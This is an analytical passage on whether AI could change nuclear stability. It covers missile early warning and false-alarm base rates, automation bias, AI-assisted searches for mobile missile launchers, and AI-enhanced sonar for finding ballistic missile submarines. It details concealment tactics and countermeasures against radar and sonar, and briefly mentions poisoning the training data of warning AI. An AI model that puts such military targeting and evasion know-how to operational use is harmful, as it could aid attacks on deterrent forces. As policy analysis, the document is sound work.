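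If a second, independent sensor had the same error rate, both would give a false alarm on the same day about ten times in 10 million days. With one real attack in that period, one of eleven double alarms would be real, or about 9 per cent. In a severe crisis, the chance of attack might be 1 in 1,000 per day, which would make the same two alarms almost conclusive.

| Chance of attack that day | One alarm | Two independent alarms |
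|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day: 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 9% |
| Crisis: 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% |

The crisis result depends on false alarms being independent and rare. Suppose a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the second, such as corrupted data on a shared network. If both sensors gave an alarm in a crisis, an attack would then be under way about 91 per cent of the time, and a state that retaliated would have a 1 in 11 chance of responding to an attack that never happened. A crisis can also increase false alarms, because both sides may be jamming radars, attacking networks and firing conventional missiles. If each sensor gave a false alarm on one day in ten during the crisis, two alarms would mean only a 9 per cent chance of attack, even if the sensors were independent.

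This affects how confidence scores should be read. Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of attacks, which have to be simulated, and false alarms, and it rates a new alarm as 99.9 per cent likely to be an attack. That score is valid only if attacks are as common as false alarms. On an ordinary day, with the numbers above, there are 10,000 false alarms for every real attack, so the true chance would be only about 9 per cent. An officer who read the score as the probability of an attack would overestimate it about elevenfold.

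Designers could correct the score by giving the model a realistic starting probability, but somebody has to choose that probability because no sensor can measure it. A general could also count the same evidence twice, by becoming more alarmed that the opponent has dispersed its missiles when the software has already raised its score for that reason.

Fusion can weaken the two-sensor rule in a similar way. If one model processes both the infrared and the radar data, a flaw in that model can produce two false alarms that seem to confirm each other. Processing the data separately until people compare the results would preserve much of the rule's value, though it would slow the process somewhat.

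### More time, or less?

Supporters of AI in warning hope mainly for better evidence and more time. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, writes that AI could spot launch preparations in satellite images, which might add hours of notice, whereas sensors can add only seconds after a launch. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles. Hays argues that clearer warning data would leave time for longer discussions among more decision-makers. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*. Greater confidence in warning was one of three main opportunities that emerged from the interviews, although the report does not present a consensus.

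Faster analysis may not give leaders more time to decide. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut et al., 2023) lists extra decision time among the ways AI could reduce nuclear risk, and lost decision time among the ways it could increase it. Either could happen because leaders choose how to use the minutes saved. A president could use them to wait for radar confirmation, while a military staff could use them to speed up the launch procedure. Early signs of launch preparations are also much more ambiguous than a missile in flight, and could tempt a frightened government to strike first.

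A lack of data is the hardest technical problem to solve. Satellites have recorded many missile tests, space launches and wartime firings, including Iraqi missiles in 1991, so developers have real examples of launches but none of a nuclear missile attack. Simulations can fill the gap only with attacks that their designers imagined. Testers can measure how often software raises a false alarm in ordinary years, but not how often it would miss a real attack. Even the false-alarm rate is hard to establish, because ten years without a false alarm would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about one in 1,200 days.

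Saltini adds that deep-learning models can report things that are not there, and that it is hard to see how they reach their outputs. A warning officer with three minutes cannot investigate why a model's output has changed. This objection is weaker for narrow tools. Northrop's filter, for instance, assesses tracks by features such as speed, shape and altitude, which an operator can check. Saltini considers AI most useful in narrow functions with backup systems and human oversight.

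Hackers could attack a model through its training data as well as its live inputs. In Hays's scenario of a crisis between NATO and Russia, months of cyberattacks include attempts to poison the data that train AI. The Pentagon certifies SBIRS through a formal process meant to ensure that it performs exactly as intended. Hays asks how that process could cover AI tools, or the newer satellites that have not been through it. If developers retrain a model whenever an opponent fields a new missile, they would presumably have to test it again each time.

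### Do people trust the machine too much?

Keeping a human in the loop protects against these errors only if the human is willing to overrule the software, and experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt this. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that pointed out problems and recommended responses. The gauges were completely reliable, while the aid was usually but not always right.

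When the aid failed to report a problem, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. In missile warning, the first kind of error could lead operators to miss an attack, and the second could lead them to believe a false alarm.

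Unlike students in a laboratory, trained warning officers practise constantly and know what is at stake, but experience may not be enough to prevent mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in 1998 that professional airline pilots made both kinds of error in a flight simulator.

People can also trust a machine too little. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. This supports training crews on how their particular system fails, as well as giving them a general introduction to AI. Commanders could also require officers to record their own assessment before they see the machine's,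 and could insert errors into exercises to see who notices.

Petrov distrusted a warning system that was new and had known faults. His case suggests that an officer whose AI had been right every day for ten years would find it much harder to say that it was wrong.

### AI as a sceptic

In 2019, Jaganath Sankaran, whom McDonnell and colleagues quote, suggested building an AI system to make the case that a launch is not happening when everyone fears that one is. This would slow down wartime decisions, unlike the AI-based command system that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin called for the same year to speed them up.

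Such a program might check whether sunlight could be causing reflections, whether an exercise was under way, whether any sensor had recently failed and whether the supposed attack made military sense. It would need different data and software from the main warning system, or it could repeat that system's mistakes. By the calculation above, reducing the rate of false alarms would also make the remaining alarms more credible.

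The accuracy of a program that screens out false alarms would be easy to overstate. With the illustrative numbers for an ordinary day, a program that dismissed every alarm would be right 9,999 times out of 10,000 but would miss the one real attack. Developers would have to test how often the program wrongly dismissed simulated attacks, which may differ from real ones. Automation bias could also lead officers to treat a dismissal as final.

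If an AI system wrongly dismisses a real attack, the harm depends on how much of the state's nuclear force would survive. The United States could lose its silo missiles and still retaliate from submarines, so it can accept the risk of using a system that is inclined to doubt warnings. A state whose weapons would mostly be destroyed on the ground has more to lose by waiting, and it would probably be less willing to install such a system.

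## Can AI-assisted sensing find mobile missiles on land?

AI-assisted sensing can help find mobile missile launchers, especially in a small country that an opponent watches constantly. No public evidence shows that any state can keep track of all of a large country's mobile launchers. The hardest part is following a launcher for hours after a sensor first detects it, which depends more on how often sensors observe the area than on how quickly software analyzes the images.

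### How a mobile launcher survives

A mobile missile is carried by a truck that also raises it to fire. The truck has little protection against a nearby nuclear explosion, so it survives by hiding. In peacetime it usually stays in a garrison. CSIS describes North Korean missile bases as small sites, mostly in narrow dead-end valleys, with underground shelters for the launchers. The crews would fire from somewhere else, so an attacker who knows every base still has to catch the trucks inside or find them after they leave.

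Lieber and Press (2017) explain in *The New Era of Counterforce* that China appears to plan to move its launchers from their garrisons to remote protected sites in a crisis. The launchers would be exposed on the way, and the sites would offer little safety if an attacker had already identified them. Lieber and Press call concealment a "fail deadly" strategy because, if an opponent learns to find the launchers, the force can become vulnerable almost overnight and its owner may not know.

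Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, recommended that China move a few launchers at a time in peacetime, under cloud, and hide them at new sites with the warheads stored elsewhere. Li estimated that the truck for the DF-31, a Chinese long-range missile, was 18 metres long and just light enough for ordinary roads. China may have accepted a smaller warhead and a shorter range to achieve that. Launchers can fire after a brief stop. In one Chinese exercise, a crew launched 27 minutes after beginning preparations.

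Crews can also use nets, decoys and disguise. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would travel in a vehicle disguised as an ordinary lorry. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, write that even in the sharpest satellite images, the vehicle would have been indistinguishable from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads.

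Support vehicles can reveal a launcher's location. Satellite detection typically relies on spotting a known group of vehicles travelling together, according to the Arms Control Association's *Advances in North Korea's Missile Program and What Comes Next*. A solid-fuelled missile can travel already fuelled, so it probably needs a smaller convoy and less time to launch. North Korea's move to solid fuel therefore removes one of the better clues to its launchers' locations.

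No country can be sure how well its mobile missiles would stay hidden in a real crisis. Bracken (2020) points out in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* that no country has ever dispersed all of them. Crews might have to hide for days, with little sleep and under orders to stay off the radio, and one careless transmission could reveal a site.

### From detection to strike

An attacker has to find a launcher, identify it, track it and strike before it moves out of reach. Good tracking makes identification easier, because if sensors follow a truck from the garrison gate, analysts don't have to identify it from later images. The planners of Discoverer II, an American space radar project that Congress ended in 2000, wanted this kind of "birth-to-death" tracking.

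When tracking of a launcher is interrupted, the number of routes it could have taken grows at every junction. Li describes how tracking software would handle this by placing a predicted track on each road leading out of an intersection the vehicle passes through. If every junction offers three ways onward, a truck that passes five junctions unseen could be on any of 243 routes. The next image may show several trucks on those routes, and the software would then have to identify the launcher again.

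The precision needed for the strike depends on the weapon. A conventional bomb has to land almost on the truck. Li calculated that two 100-kiloton nuclear warheads could cover every stretch of road that a launcher could reach at 20 km/h during a submarine missile's 14-minute flight. If the launcher moved at 40 km/h, it would take eight warheads. Li concluded that the United States had enough warheads to destroy all of the roughly 20 such launchers if it knew where they were. The launchers could not have escaped by moving during the missile's flight, so their survival depended on staying hidden beforehand.

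### How quickly the search area grows

A launcher that drives at v kilometres an hour for t hours after its last sighting could be anywhere in a circle of π(vt)² square kilometres. The table assumes a speed of 50 km/h and uses Li's figure for China's average road density, 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre. For illustration, the last column assumes that every five kilometres of road has one tunnel, shed or dense wood that could hide a launcher.

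| Time since last sighting | Area (sq km) | Road inside it (km) | Possible hiding places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 220 | 37 | 7 |
| 24 minutes | 1,260 | 214 | 43 |
| 1 hour | 7,850 | 1,335 | 270 |

Roads narrow the search for a mobile missile because a 50-tonne truck cannot drive across most fields. They also bend, so the truck will rarely get as far from its starting point as it could in a straight line. But China has built many more roads since Li wrote, and every possible hiding place adds to the search because an image of a shed roof does not show what is under it. AI could rank these places by terrain and by where crews have hidden before. That would shorten the search considerably if the crews have fixed habits, but much less if they vary them.

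Clouds and darkness lengthen the gaps. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that optical satellites can observe land only about 30 per cent of the time. If a camera passed over every hour and each pass had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, usable images would be three hours and 20 minutes apart on average. In a gap that long, the circle grows to about 87,000 square kilometres. Nights and storms last for hours, so some gaps would be much longer.

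Faster processing helps only if the satellites also pass often. The average age of the latest image is half the time between passes plus the processing time. The next table shows the search area at that average age, again assuming a speed of 50 km/h.

| Time between passes | Area if processing takes 30 minutes (sq km) | Area if processing takes 1 minute (sq km) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1,230,000 | 1,130,000 |
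| 1 hour | 7,850 | 2,100 |
| 10 minutes | 2,670 | 79 |

AI that saves 29 minutes shrinks the search area by only 8 per cent if satellites pass once a day, but by 97 per cent if they pass every ten minutes. In 2024, the American company Planet's 21 SkySat satellites gave an average of six views a day of any one place, and Planet planned to raise this to 30. Its smaller satellites photograph the whole Earth daily, but their pixels are four metres wide, so an 18-metre launcher would appear as a smudge four or five pixels long.

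The weapon's flight time adds to all these figures. Even if the image reached the attacker instantly, a launcher driving at 50 km/h during a fourteen-minute flight could be anywhere in a circle of about 430 square kilometres. In *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green expected that machine learning could in principle help locate launchers, but warned that a disarming strike needs real-time information.

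### The case that hiding is getting harder

Lieber and Press argue that computers are undermining both main ways of protecting nuclear weapons, through more accurate warheads that threaten silos and better remote sensing that threatens truck-mounted missiles. They base the argument about trucks on several changes happening together: drones and unattended ground sensors now supplement satellites, and the new sensors pick up more kinds of signal, watch for longer and transmit immediately.

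Lieber and Press illustrated this by calculating how much of North Korea's road network remote sensors could cover. Such a calculation adds up the stretches of road each satellite can see on each pass, excluding those hidden by hills. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, called the analysis impressive but thought it could give an exaggerated impression. Lieber and Press acknowledge in a footnote that the results do not apply directly to much bigger countries such as Russia and China. China has about 80 times North Korea's area and Russia about 140 times. Coverage is also only the first requirement, since a radar that can see a road may still fail to recognise the truck on it.

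Lieber and Press write in their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge". They expect rich countries to be able to keep their forces safe, at considerable cost. They argue that mobile forces are becoming easier to find, and their argument is strongest for small, poor states with powerful enemies.

Bracken goes further and expects tracking to improve greatly as AI directs many sensors together and extracts targets from their data. The sources would include drone video, mobile phones, security cameras, hacked computers and human informants. Assessments based on satellites alone could therefore seriously understate the danger, because a driver's phone can reveal a truck that radar cannot detect. But phones and cameras are most useful where there are people and networks, and a disciplined missile unit in a remote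 valley can leave its phones behind.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that hiding is far more complex now that a missile crew has to defeat radar and cameras at the same time. That is true of camouflage nets, which may fool a camera and still let radar through, but a tunnel or a solid roof blocks both.

### Can radar satellites follow the trucks?

Only radar works through cloud and at night, so the dispute is largely about radar satellites, which have two modes. Synthetic aperture radar produces an image, in which a parked launcher may be visible. Moving-target radar detects vehicles by the slight change in frequency that their motion gives to the echo, so it loses a truck that stops. A military hunting mobile launchers needs both modes and has to switch between them without losing the target.

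Li tested a proposed American system of 21 space-based moving-target radars against simple evasion and found three weaknesses. The first was that obstacles could block the radar's view. Three-storey buildings beside the road would hide a launcher from any satellite lower than 51 degrees above the horizon, and the radar could not detect ground targets from above 70 degrees, so it had less than a one in four chance of seeing the launcher. The chance was similar among steep hills and almost zero on a road lined with trees.

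The radar could also lose a truck driving across its line of sight, which would seem to stand still because the radar measures only movement towards or away from the satellite. Li calculated that a launcher on a straight road could disappear for 36 to 100 seconds and travel 200 to 560 metres in that time. Most turns would cause a similar loss, and at a busy junction the radar could not distinguish the launcher from other vehicles that reappeared.

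Finally, China could put a flat-sided cover over the truck to reflect radar waves away from the satellite. Li measured the effect by the truck's radar cross-section, or how large it appears to radar. Cutting that from 10 square metres to 2 would raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to 50. Cutting it to 0.2 would raise the number to 200, and cutting it to the theoretical limit of 0.01 would raise it to 2,139.

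A constellation of 200 radar satellites seemed far too expensive in 2007, when a Congressional Budget Office study cited by Fetter and Sankaran put the cost of designing and building 21 large ones at $33–46 billion. Those 21 would have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE has since built radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Each covers about a hundredth of the area that one of the large radars would have covered, so matching the 21 would take 2,100 of them, which would cost roughly $10–20 billion to build, before launch and operation. This comparison accounts only for area, and a small radar would also be worse at distinguishing a slow truck from the ground around it.

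The most detailed model of the problem is *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MacDonald simulated different satellite constellations many times, estimated the hunter's uncertainty about each missile truck's position and calculated the attack needed to cover that uncertainty. Tracking the trucks would require at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. Many countermeasures were cheap or already available, so MacDonald thought it unlikely that current or future space radars would seriously threaten mobile missiles.

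Cheap satellites weaken the cost part of that argument. They also weaken some of Li's countermeasures, since a truck hidden from one satellite may be visible to another at a different angle. But they don't help find launchers in tunnels, and moving-target radar will rarely detect a launcher that hardly ever moves.

In a later talk, MacDonald argued that much of the literature vastly underestimates the difficulty of finding mobile missiles because it assumes crews will operate them badly. Stanford FSI's summary of the talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), describes a model that combines several sensors. The central disagreement is perhaps over how well missile forces will be run. Li and MacDonald show what a well-run force could do, while Bracken emphasises mistakes, informants and leaks. Real forces lie somewhere between, and an outsider can't easily tell where.

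Critics also point out that surveillance aircraft can carry powerful radars close to the target, but cannot fly over another country in peacetime and can be shot down by air defences in war. This is a much greater obstacle over Russia or China than over a country with weak defences. Fetter and Sankaran also stress the enormous amount of data that persistent radar produces, which has to be processed on board or sent to the ground. This objection has weakened the most, because AI and cheaper computing make the data easier to process.

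### The hunts in Iraq and Iran

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers. An American-led coalition controlled the sky and searched hard for the launchers, but post-war reviews could not confirm that its aircraft had destroyed any. The Atlantic Council (2017) writes that potential adversaries learned from this that fixed launchers were vulnerable and mobile ones were difficult to find. In 2011 Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, said of North Korea's plans that "finding mobile missiles is very tough".

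Lieber and Press argue that the United States could do much better now, and the recent wars with Iran offer a partial test. In June 2025, the Israeli military claimed to have destroyed a large share of Iran's launchers. The Iraqi case shows that such claims need confirmation from the ground, because burnt-out decoys and tanker trucks can look like destroyed launchers. Israeli aircraft and drones could also search parts of Iran for days, which no attacker would be able to do in Russia.

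The competing American figures from 2026 count missiles rather than launchers:

| Date | Source | Iran's remaining missiles |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | President Trump | 18 per cent |
| 5 June 2026 | President Trump | 21 to 22 per cent |
| Mid-November 2026 | US estimate reported in the press | 1,500 to 2,500, at least half the pre-war stock |

The first two come from AFP's *Trump says Iran has '22 percent' of missiles left*. The third is from a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Israeli news site Ynet (Ben Ari, 2026, *The intelligence assessment that contradicts the declarations of "destruction"*). Iran may have built or recovered missiles between June and November, so the later estimate does not prove that Trump's figures were wrong when he gave them. But the gap is wide enough to justify caution about early claims of success, including claims about launchers.

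Missile counts are a poor measure of success in finding launchers. Bombing a depot can destroy hundreds of missiles without touching a launcher, and a country with many missiles but few launchers can fire only a few at a time. Iran's continued firing is better evidence. In the first week of June, about two months after American forces completed 38 days of strikes, Iran fired dozens of missiles towards its neighbours, and Kuwait reported intercepting 30 ballistic missiles in one attack. Some launchers had therefore survived, or Iran had repaired or replaced those it lost. Throughout the campaign, AI had helped the United States combine its intelligence, mainly through the Maven Smart System.

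Both wars differ from a nuclear first strike in ways that mostly made the attacker's task easier. A conventional campaign lasts for weeks, so analysts can learn the enemy's habits. Each launch that infrared satellites detect also gives them a new position to search from. In a nuclear first strike, that clue would arrive too late because the missile would already be on its way. A conventional attacker can also succeed by reducing the number of missiles the enemy fires each day, while an attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation might find even one surviving launcher unacceptable.

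### Searching for launchers with computer vision

Companies now sell AI searches for mobile missiles. SI Analytics, a South Korean firm, uses software to search optical images from several satellite operators for unusual activity in areas where North Korea operates ballistic missiles, according to Defense Daily's *Korean Satellite Analytics Company Launches Program Aimed At North Korean Ballistic Missiles*. The company says the software detects anomalies in near-real time. Its announcement is good evidence that the product exists, but doesn't show how many launchers the software finds. A buyer would need to know the area searched, the time taken, the share of launchers missed and the number of false alarms per thousand square kilometres.

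Checking false alarms also takes time, during which the launchers can move. North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometres, or 12 million squares measuring 100 metres on each side. If a detector wrongly flagged one empty square in 10,000 and found 90 of 100 launchers standing in the open, a single scan of the country would produce about 1,200 false alarms and 90 real detections. One analyst spending a minute on each would need about 21 hours to check them all. Twenty-one analysts could do it in about an hour, by which time each launcher could be 50 kilometres away.

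The same detector would raise about 96,000 false alarms in one scan of China, enough to occupy 1,600 analysts for an hour. Searching only near roads and known bases would greatly reduce the number of false alarms, but could miss a launcher that had gone somewhere new. Launchers in tunnels would not appear in either country's totals, however good the detector.

A false-alarm rate measured in peacetime might not hold in a crisis. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a country may not practise with all its countermeasures where others can watch, so a detector could perform well on every exercise and then face disguises it has never seen. Its developers could retrain it on the new disguises during a long conventional war, but they probably would not have time in the days before a nuclear war.

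## Can AI find ballistic missile submarines?

AI has much less sensor data for finding submarines than for finding missile trucks. A truck in the open is visible in any sharp image, but a submerged submarine emits almost nothing that a distant sensor can detect except sound, and modern boats are quiet. AI can probably help sonar operators detect a quiet boat from somewhat farther away. Tracking every boat in a large fleet is much harder, and no published evidence suggests that any navy could do it against the quietest ballistic missile submarines.

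### Why submarines are hard to hear

Sound can travel tens or hundreds of kilometres through seawater, while light and radio waves travel at most about 100 metres, according to *Climate Change and Military Power*, a study of how warming seas affect sonar. Passive sonar only listens, so it does not reveal the searcher. Active sonar sends out pulses, so it also works against a silent submarine. But the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo (Stefanick 2025, *Undersea nuclear forces*).

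To keep submarines quiet, builders isolate noisy machinery from the hull and crews sail slowly on patrol. Nuclear submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French boat did in the Atlantic in 2009. Stefanick cites a Chinese navy study of how far away American sonar could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific. An array of microphones towed by a ship would detect a slow submarine from only 1 to 6 kilometres away, and a long array on the seabed would detect it from 5 to 63 kilometres.

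These ranges vary so widely partly because ocean conditions vary. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can change by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Near Hainan Island, a small change in direction can alter the strength of the arriving sound by a factor of 100 to 1,000. American SSBNs also have tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean to hide in.

### The passive sonar equation

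Engineers estimate whether a listener will detect a submarine with the passive sonar equation:

SE = SL − TL − (NL − AG) − DT

Signal excess = source level − transmission loss − (noise level − array gain) − detection threshold. Every term is in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which an increase of 3 decibels about doubles the sound power and an increase of 10 multiplies it by ten. Source level is how loud the submarine is, and transmission loss is how much the sound weakens on its way to the receiver. Array gain is the benefit of combining many hydrophones (underwater microphones) to favour sound from one direction. The detection threshold is how far the signal must stand out from the noise to keep false alarms tolerable. Detection becomes likely when the signal excess rises above zero.

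Better processing can raise the array gain or lower the threshold. The added range depends on how the sound spreads. In deep water, sound may spread spherically, losing 20 log₁₀ r decibels over a distance r. Sound trapped between the surface and the seabed spreads cylindrically, losing 10 log₁₀ r decibels. An improvement of G decibels therefore multiplies the range by 10^(G/20) for spherical spreading and by 10^(G/10) for cylindrical spreading.

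In real seas, the loss of sound with distance r often falls between cylindrical spreading (10 log₁₀ r) and spherical spreading (20 log₁₀ r). Premus, Abbot and colleagues (2025) played an artificial whale call off New England and measured a loss of 17 log₁₀ r. They found that a 32-channel array could detect the call from 3.6 times as far away as a single hydrophone could.

| Gain from processing | Range, spherical spreading | Range, 17 log₁₀ r | Range, cylindrical spreading |
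|---|---|---|---|
| 3 decibels | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 6 decibels | 2 times | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| 10 decibels | 3.2 times | 3.9 times | 10 times |

By the same arithmetic, submarines become harder to detect when the sea gets louder or they get quieter. Stefanick reports that shipping has been raising noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian SSBNs patrol, by about 10 decibels a decade. At that rate, three years of extra noise would cancel a 3-decibel gain from AI. Warming may also shorten detection ranges. *Climate Change and Military Power* compares simulated conditions in 1970–1999 and 2070–2099 and finds that detection could become significantly harder in the middle latitudes of the North Atlantic but would change little in the South China Sea.

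### What AI could add to sonar

A single faint tone could be a submarine or random noise. Several weak cues together are more convincing, such as a tone that persists, comes from a steady direction and has harmonics that change with it. *From Signals to Evidence* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that extracts such cues from a hydrophone array and passes them to a language model. The model outputs whether a target is present, its bearing, its tones and a confidence score for each finding. The paper reports reliable detection in both artificial and ocean-like noise. But the team trained the system on simulated sound, and the radar networks that Shaya tested did badly in settings unlike their training data.

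AI performs worst when the signal is very weak, which is when submarine hunters most need it. In *Angle-distance decomposition*, a 2025 test of deep learning on active sonar, the proposed model found 89.5 per cent of targets when the signal was ten times as strong as the noise. The performance of several rival networks fell considerably when signal and noise were equally strong. Stefanick finds the same weakness across published work and notes that the most successful systems combine neural networks with ocean physics.

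Software has to classify each detected sound as coming from an SSBN, another ship or a whale. A search of a large area can involve millions of these classifications an hour. At a million an hour, an error rate of one in a million would still produce 24 false contacts a day, and each could draw a ship or aircraft away from the search. Training a classifier also requires recordings of the target, which are presumably scarcest for the newest and quietest boats.

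AI could also combine data from many cheap sensors. Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI, a British defence research institute, argued in Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024) that navies have enough good sensors and struggle mainly to sort the data. Sensors that classify sounds on board need to send only short messages. A central computer can find weaker signals by combining the raw sound from many sensors before classifying it, but this requires sending far more data, which is most practical where a cable runs to shore.

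Stefanick expects neural networks to help a navy find attack submarines that enter the patrol areas of its ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) more than they help those attack submarines find the SSBNs. This is because the navy can record the background continuously with sensors fixed in home waters, and it can label the recordings for training because it knows where its own vessels are.

### Looking for wakes from space

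A moving submarine pushes up a slight hump in the water above it and leaves a V-shaped wake behind. Navies have tried since the 1970s to detect these traces with radar satellites. *Non-acoustic Submarine Detection* (Lisman, 2019) gives the height of the hump as 1.6 centimetres for an American Ohio-class ballistic missile submarine travelling at 10 metres a second, 100 metres down. The height is roughly proportional to the square of the speed, so at 2.5 metres a second, a more plausible patrol speed, the hump would be about 1 millimetre high, among ocean waves that are often more than a metre high.

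Wakes spread over a larger area than the hump, so image-recognition software has more of a pattern to find. In a Chinese simulation quoted by Stefanick, radar could identify a wake under the right conditions, but the chance dropped dramatically if the submarine was slow or deep or the wind was strong. SSBNs can stay slow and deep. Radar satellites might do better against attack submarines, which sometimes have to move fast in shallow water.

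Lidar, which measures reflected laser pulses, can detect objects below the sea surface. Lisman estimates its reach at about 200 metres, though murky water and bad weather reduce it. Stefanick calculates that a satellite moving at 7 kilometres a second would need about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a 10-metre-wide hull three times. At one joule per pulse, that requires a 2-kilowatt laser. Cloud, which covers the Taiwan Strait 50 to nearly 80 per cent of the time, would still interrupt tracking, and any other object 10 metres across could cause a false alarm.

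### Sanchez's assessment of the technologies

*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, *International Security*, August 2026) examines the technologies that analysts most often cite as threats to ballistic missile submarines. It concludes that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and that a threat to the submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

Sanchez's *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, a seminar summary for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a method that combines a broad survey with order-of-magnitude analyses. These rough calculations show whether a technology falls short by a little or by a factor of hundreds.

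| Technology | Sanchez's finding |
|---|---|
| Quantum sensors | Do not address the current technical limits on detection |
| Advanced acoustic sensors | Do not address those limits either |
| Space-based sensors | Would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future |
| Lidar | Would also need implausibly large advances |
| AI applied to passive sonar | The most promising approach, but with evolutionary rather than revolutionary gains |

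The sonar equation suggests that a more sensitive hydrophone would add little if the sea is already louder than the instrument's own electronic noise, because it would pick up more of the sea as well as more of the submarine. AI can help without a new sensor by lowering the detection threshold, a different term in the equation.

Sanchez judged AI by unclassified results, and navies may have better algorithms and far better recordings. Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare research since 1985, independently expects SSBNs to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years. But the Pentagon reviewed Stefanick's article before publication, so a secret breakthrough would not appear in either work. The Belfer Center's summary of Sanchez's article also limits the conclusion to SSBN forces that are survivable today, which leaves open how well AI could find noisy submarines.

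### Why some expect transparent oceans

Several analysts have predicted that submarines will lose their ability to hide. In Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2015), the former submariner Bryan Clark argued that new sensors and greater computing power were making submarines much easier to detect. *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (2020), from the Australian National University, looked 30 years ahead and concluded that the advantages of ballistic missile submarines were "likely to evaporate". David Stupples, who directs electronic warfare research at City St George's, University of London, suggested an earlier date in The Conversation, writing that by the 2030s sensors may make the oceans as transparent as radar made the skies in the last century.

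One of Stupples's reasons is that undersea internet cables could also be used as microphones, because sound slightly strains the optical fibres inside them. A cable across an ocean could in principle detect a submarine passing over it. But cables lie on fixed routes, so an SSBN could patrol for weeks without crossing one, and a crossing would reveal its position only at that moment.

Stupples also expects algorithms to learn how submarines behave and forecast their positions, much as meteorologists forecast the weather. But meteorologists measure the atmosphere every day and can check their forecasts, while a navy that rarely detects an opponent's SSBNs has few past tracks to learn from. A captain who only has to stay hidden within missile range can also choose a course at random.

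Uncrewed vessels are a more serious possibility. Stupples notes that the US Navy's Sea Hunter, an uncrewed surface ship, has tracked a diesel-electric submarine for extended periods without human intervention. Such a ship could follow a submarine openly, but it would first have to find the submarine, and it would be easy to attack in wartime.

Underwater drones are harder to spot but have less endurance, so they would have to follow an SSBN in relays. Stefanick assumes that one drone could call another from 10 kilometres away, which is optimistic because the submarine could hear a call that loud. At that range, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones. The number depends on how far the drones can communicate, so longer endurance would not reduce it.

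Stupples's best argument is that data fusion can turn several weak signs into a confident detection. Sanchez's survey assesses each technology separately, so it could understate what several weak ones achieve together. But fusion requires at least two sensors to pick up the same submarine, and only one may be able to pick up a slow, deep SSBN. Adding sensors also produces more false contacts. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that tracking software can lose its targets once false alarms become too dense, even with unlimited computing power.

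Transparency is more plausible in a small area. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that NASA had combined several sensors over a patch of coastal water and seen everything down to the seabed, but that nobody could do this across an entire ocean. Stupples also calls the wider vision "technically ambitious" for now.

### China's undersea sensor network

China is trying to build such coverage in the seas near its coast. Graham and Singer (2025), in *Indo-Pacific security*, describe the plan, known as Transparent Ocean, as a network with five layers:

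- satellites with radar and lidar, to pick out places for the other layers to examine
- buoys and uncrewed surface vessels, which relay underwater messages to satellites or the shore
- gliders, floats and underwater drones that patrol for weeks
- hydrophone arrays and docking stations on the seabed, linked by cable
- a data fusion centre called the Deep Blue Brain, which would combine the data and direct the sensors

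Some of the technology for underwater surveillance already exists. Zhejiang University linked seabed probes to the shore in 2014, and Chinese gliders have completed very long voyages in the Pacific. In 2017 Chinese state media announced a plan to spend more than 2 billion renminbi, about $300 million, on underwater surveillance in the South and East China Seas. China is also testing two designs of underwater drone about 40 metres long, with a claimed range of 18,500 kilometres.

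In *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) judges that the whole network, from the sensors to the algorithms, is still in development. Horowitz thinks AI is unlikely to make the oceans transparent because underwater communication is so difficult. Graham and Singer are more alarmed, but they also call reliability the bottleneck, since optical links need clear water and sound signals degrade near busy coasts.

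The best-known performance figure comes from a Chinese simulation in which AI-directed hunting cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5% (Chen, 2025, *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*). The study's lead author, Meng Hao, works at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute (Report, 2025, *AI may cut submarine's survival chance to 5%*). RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* points out that the simulation assumed several layers of linked sensors already in place, and presumably detailed data on how the target sounds. RUSI treats the result as support for the concept, mainly at chokepoints and in waters China controls, and not as a measure of an existing system.

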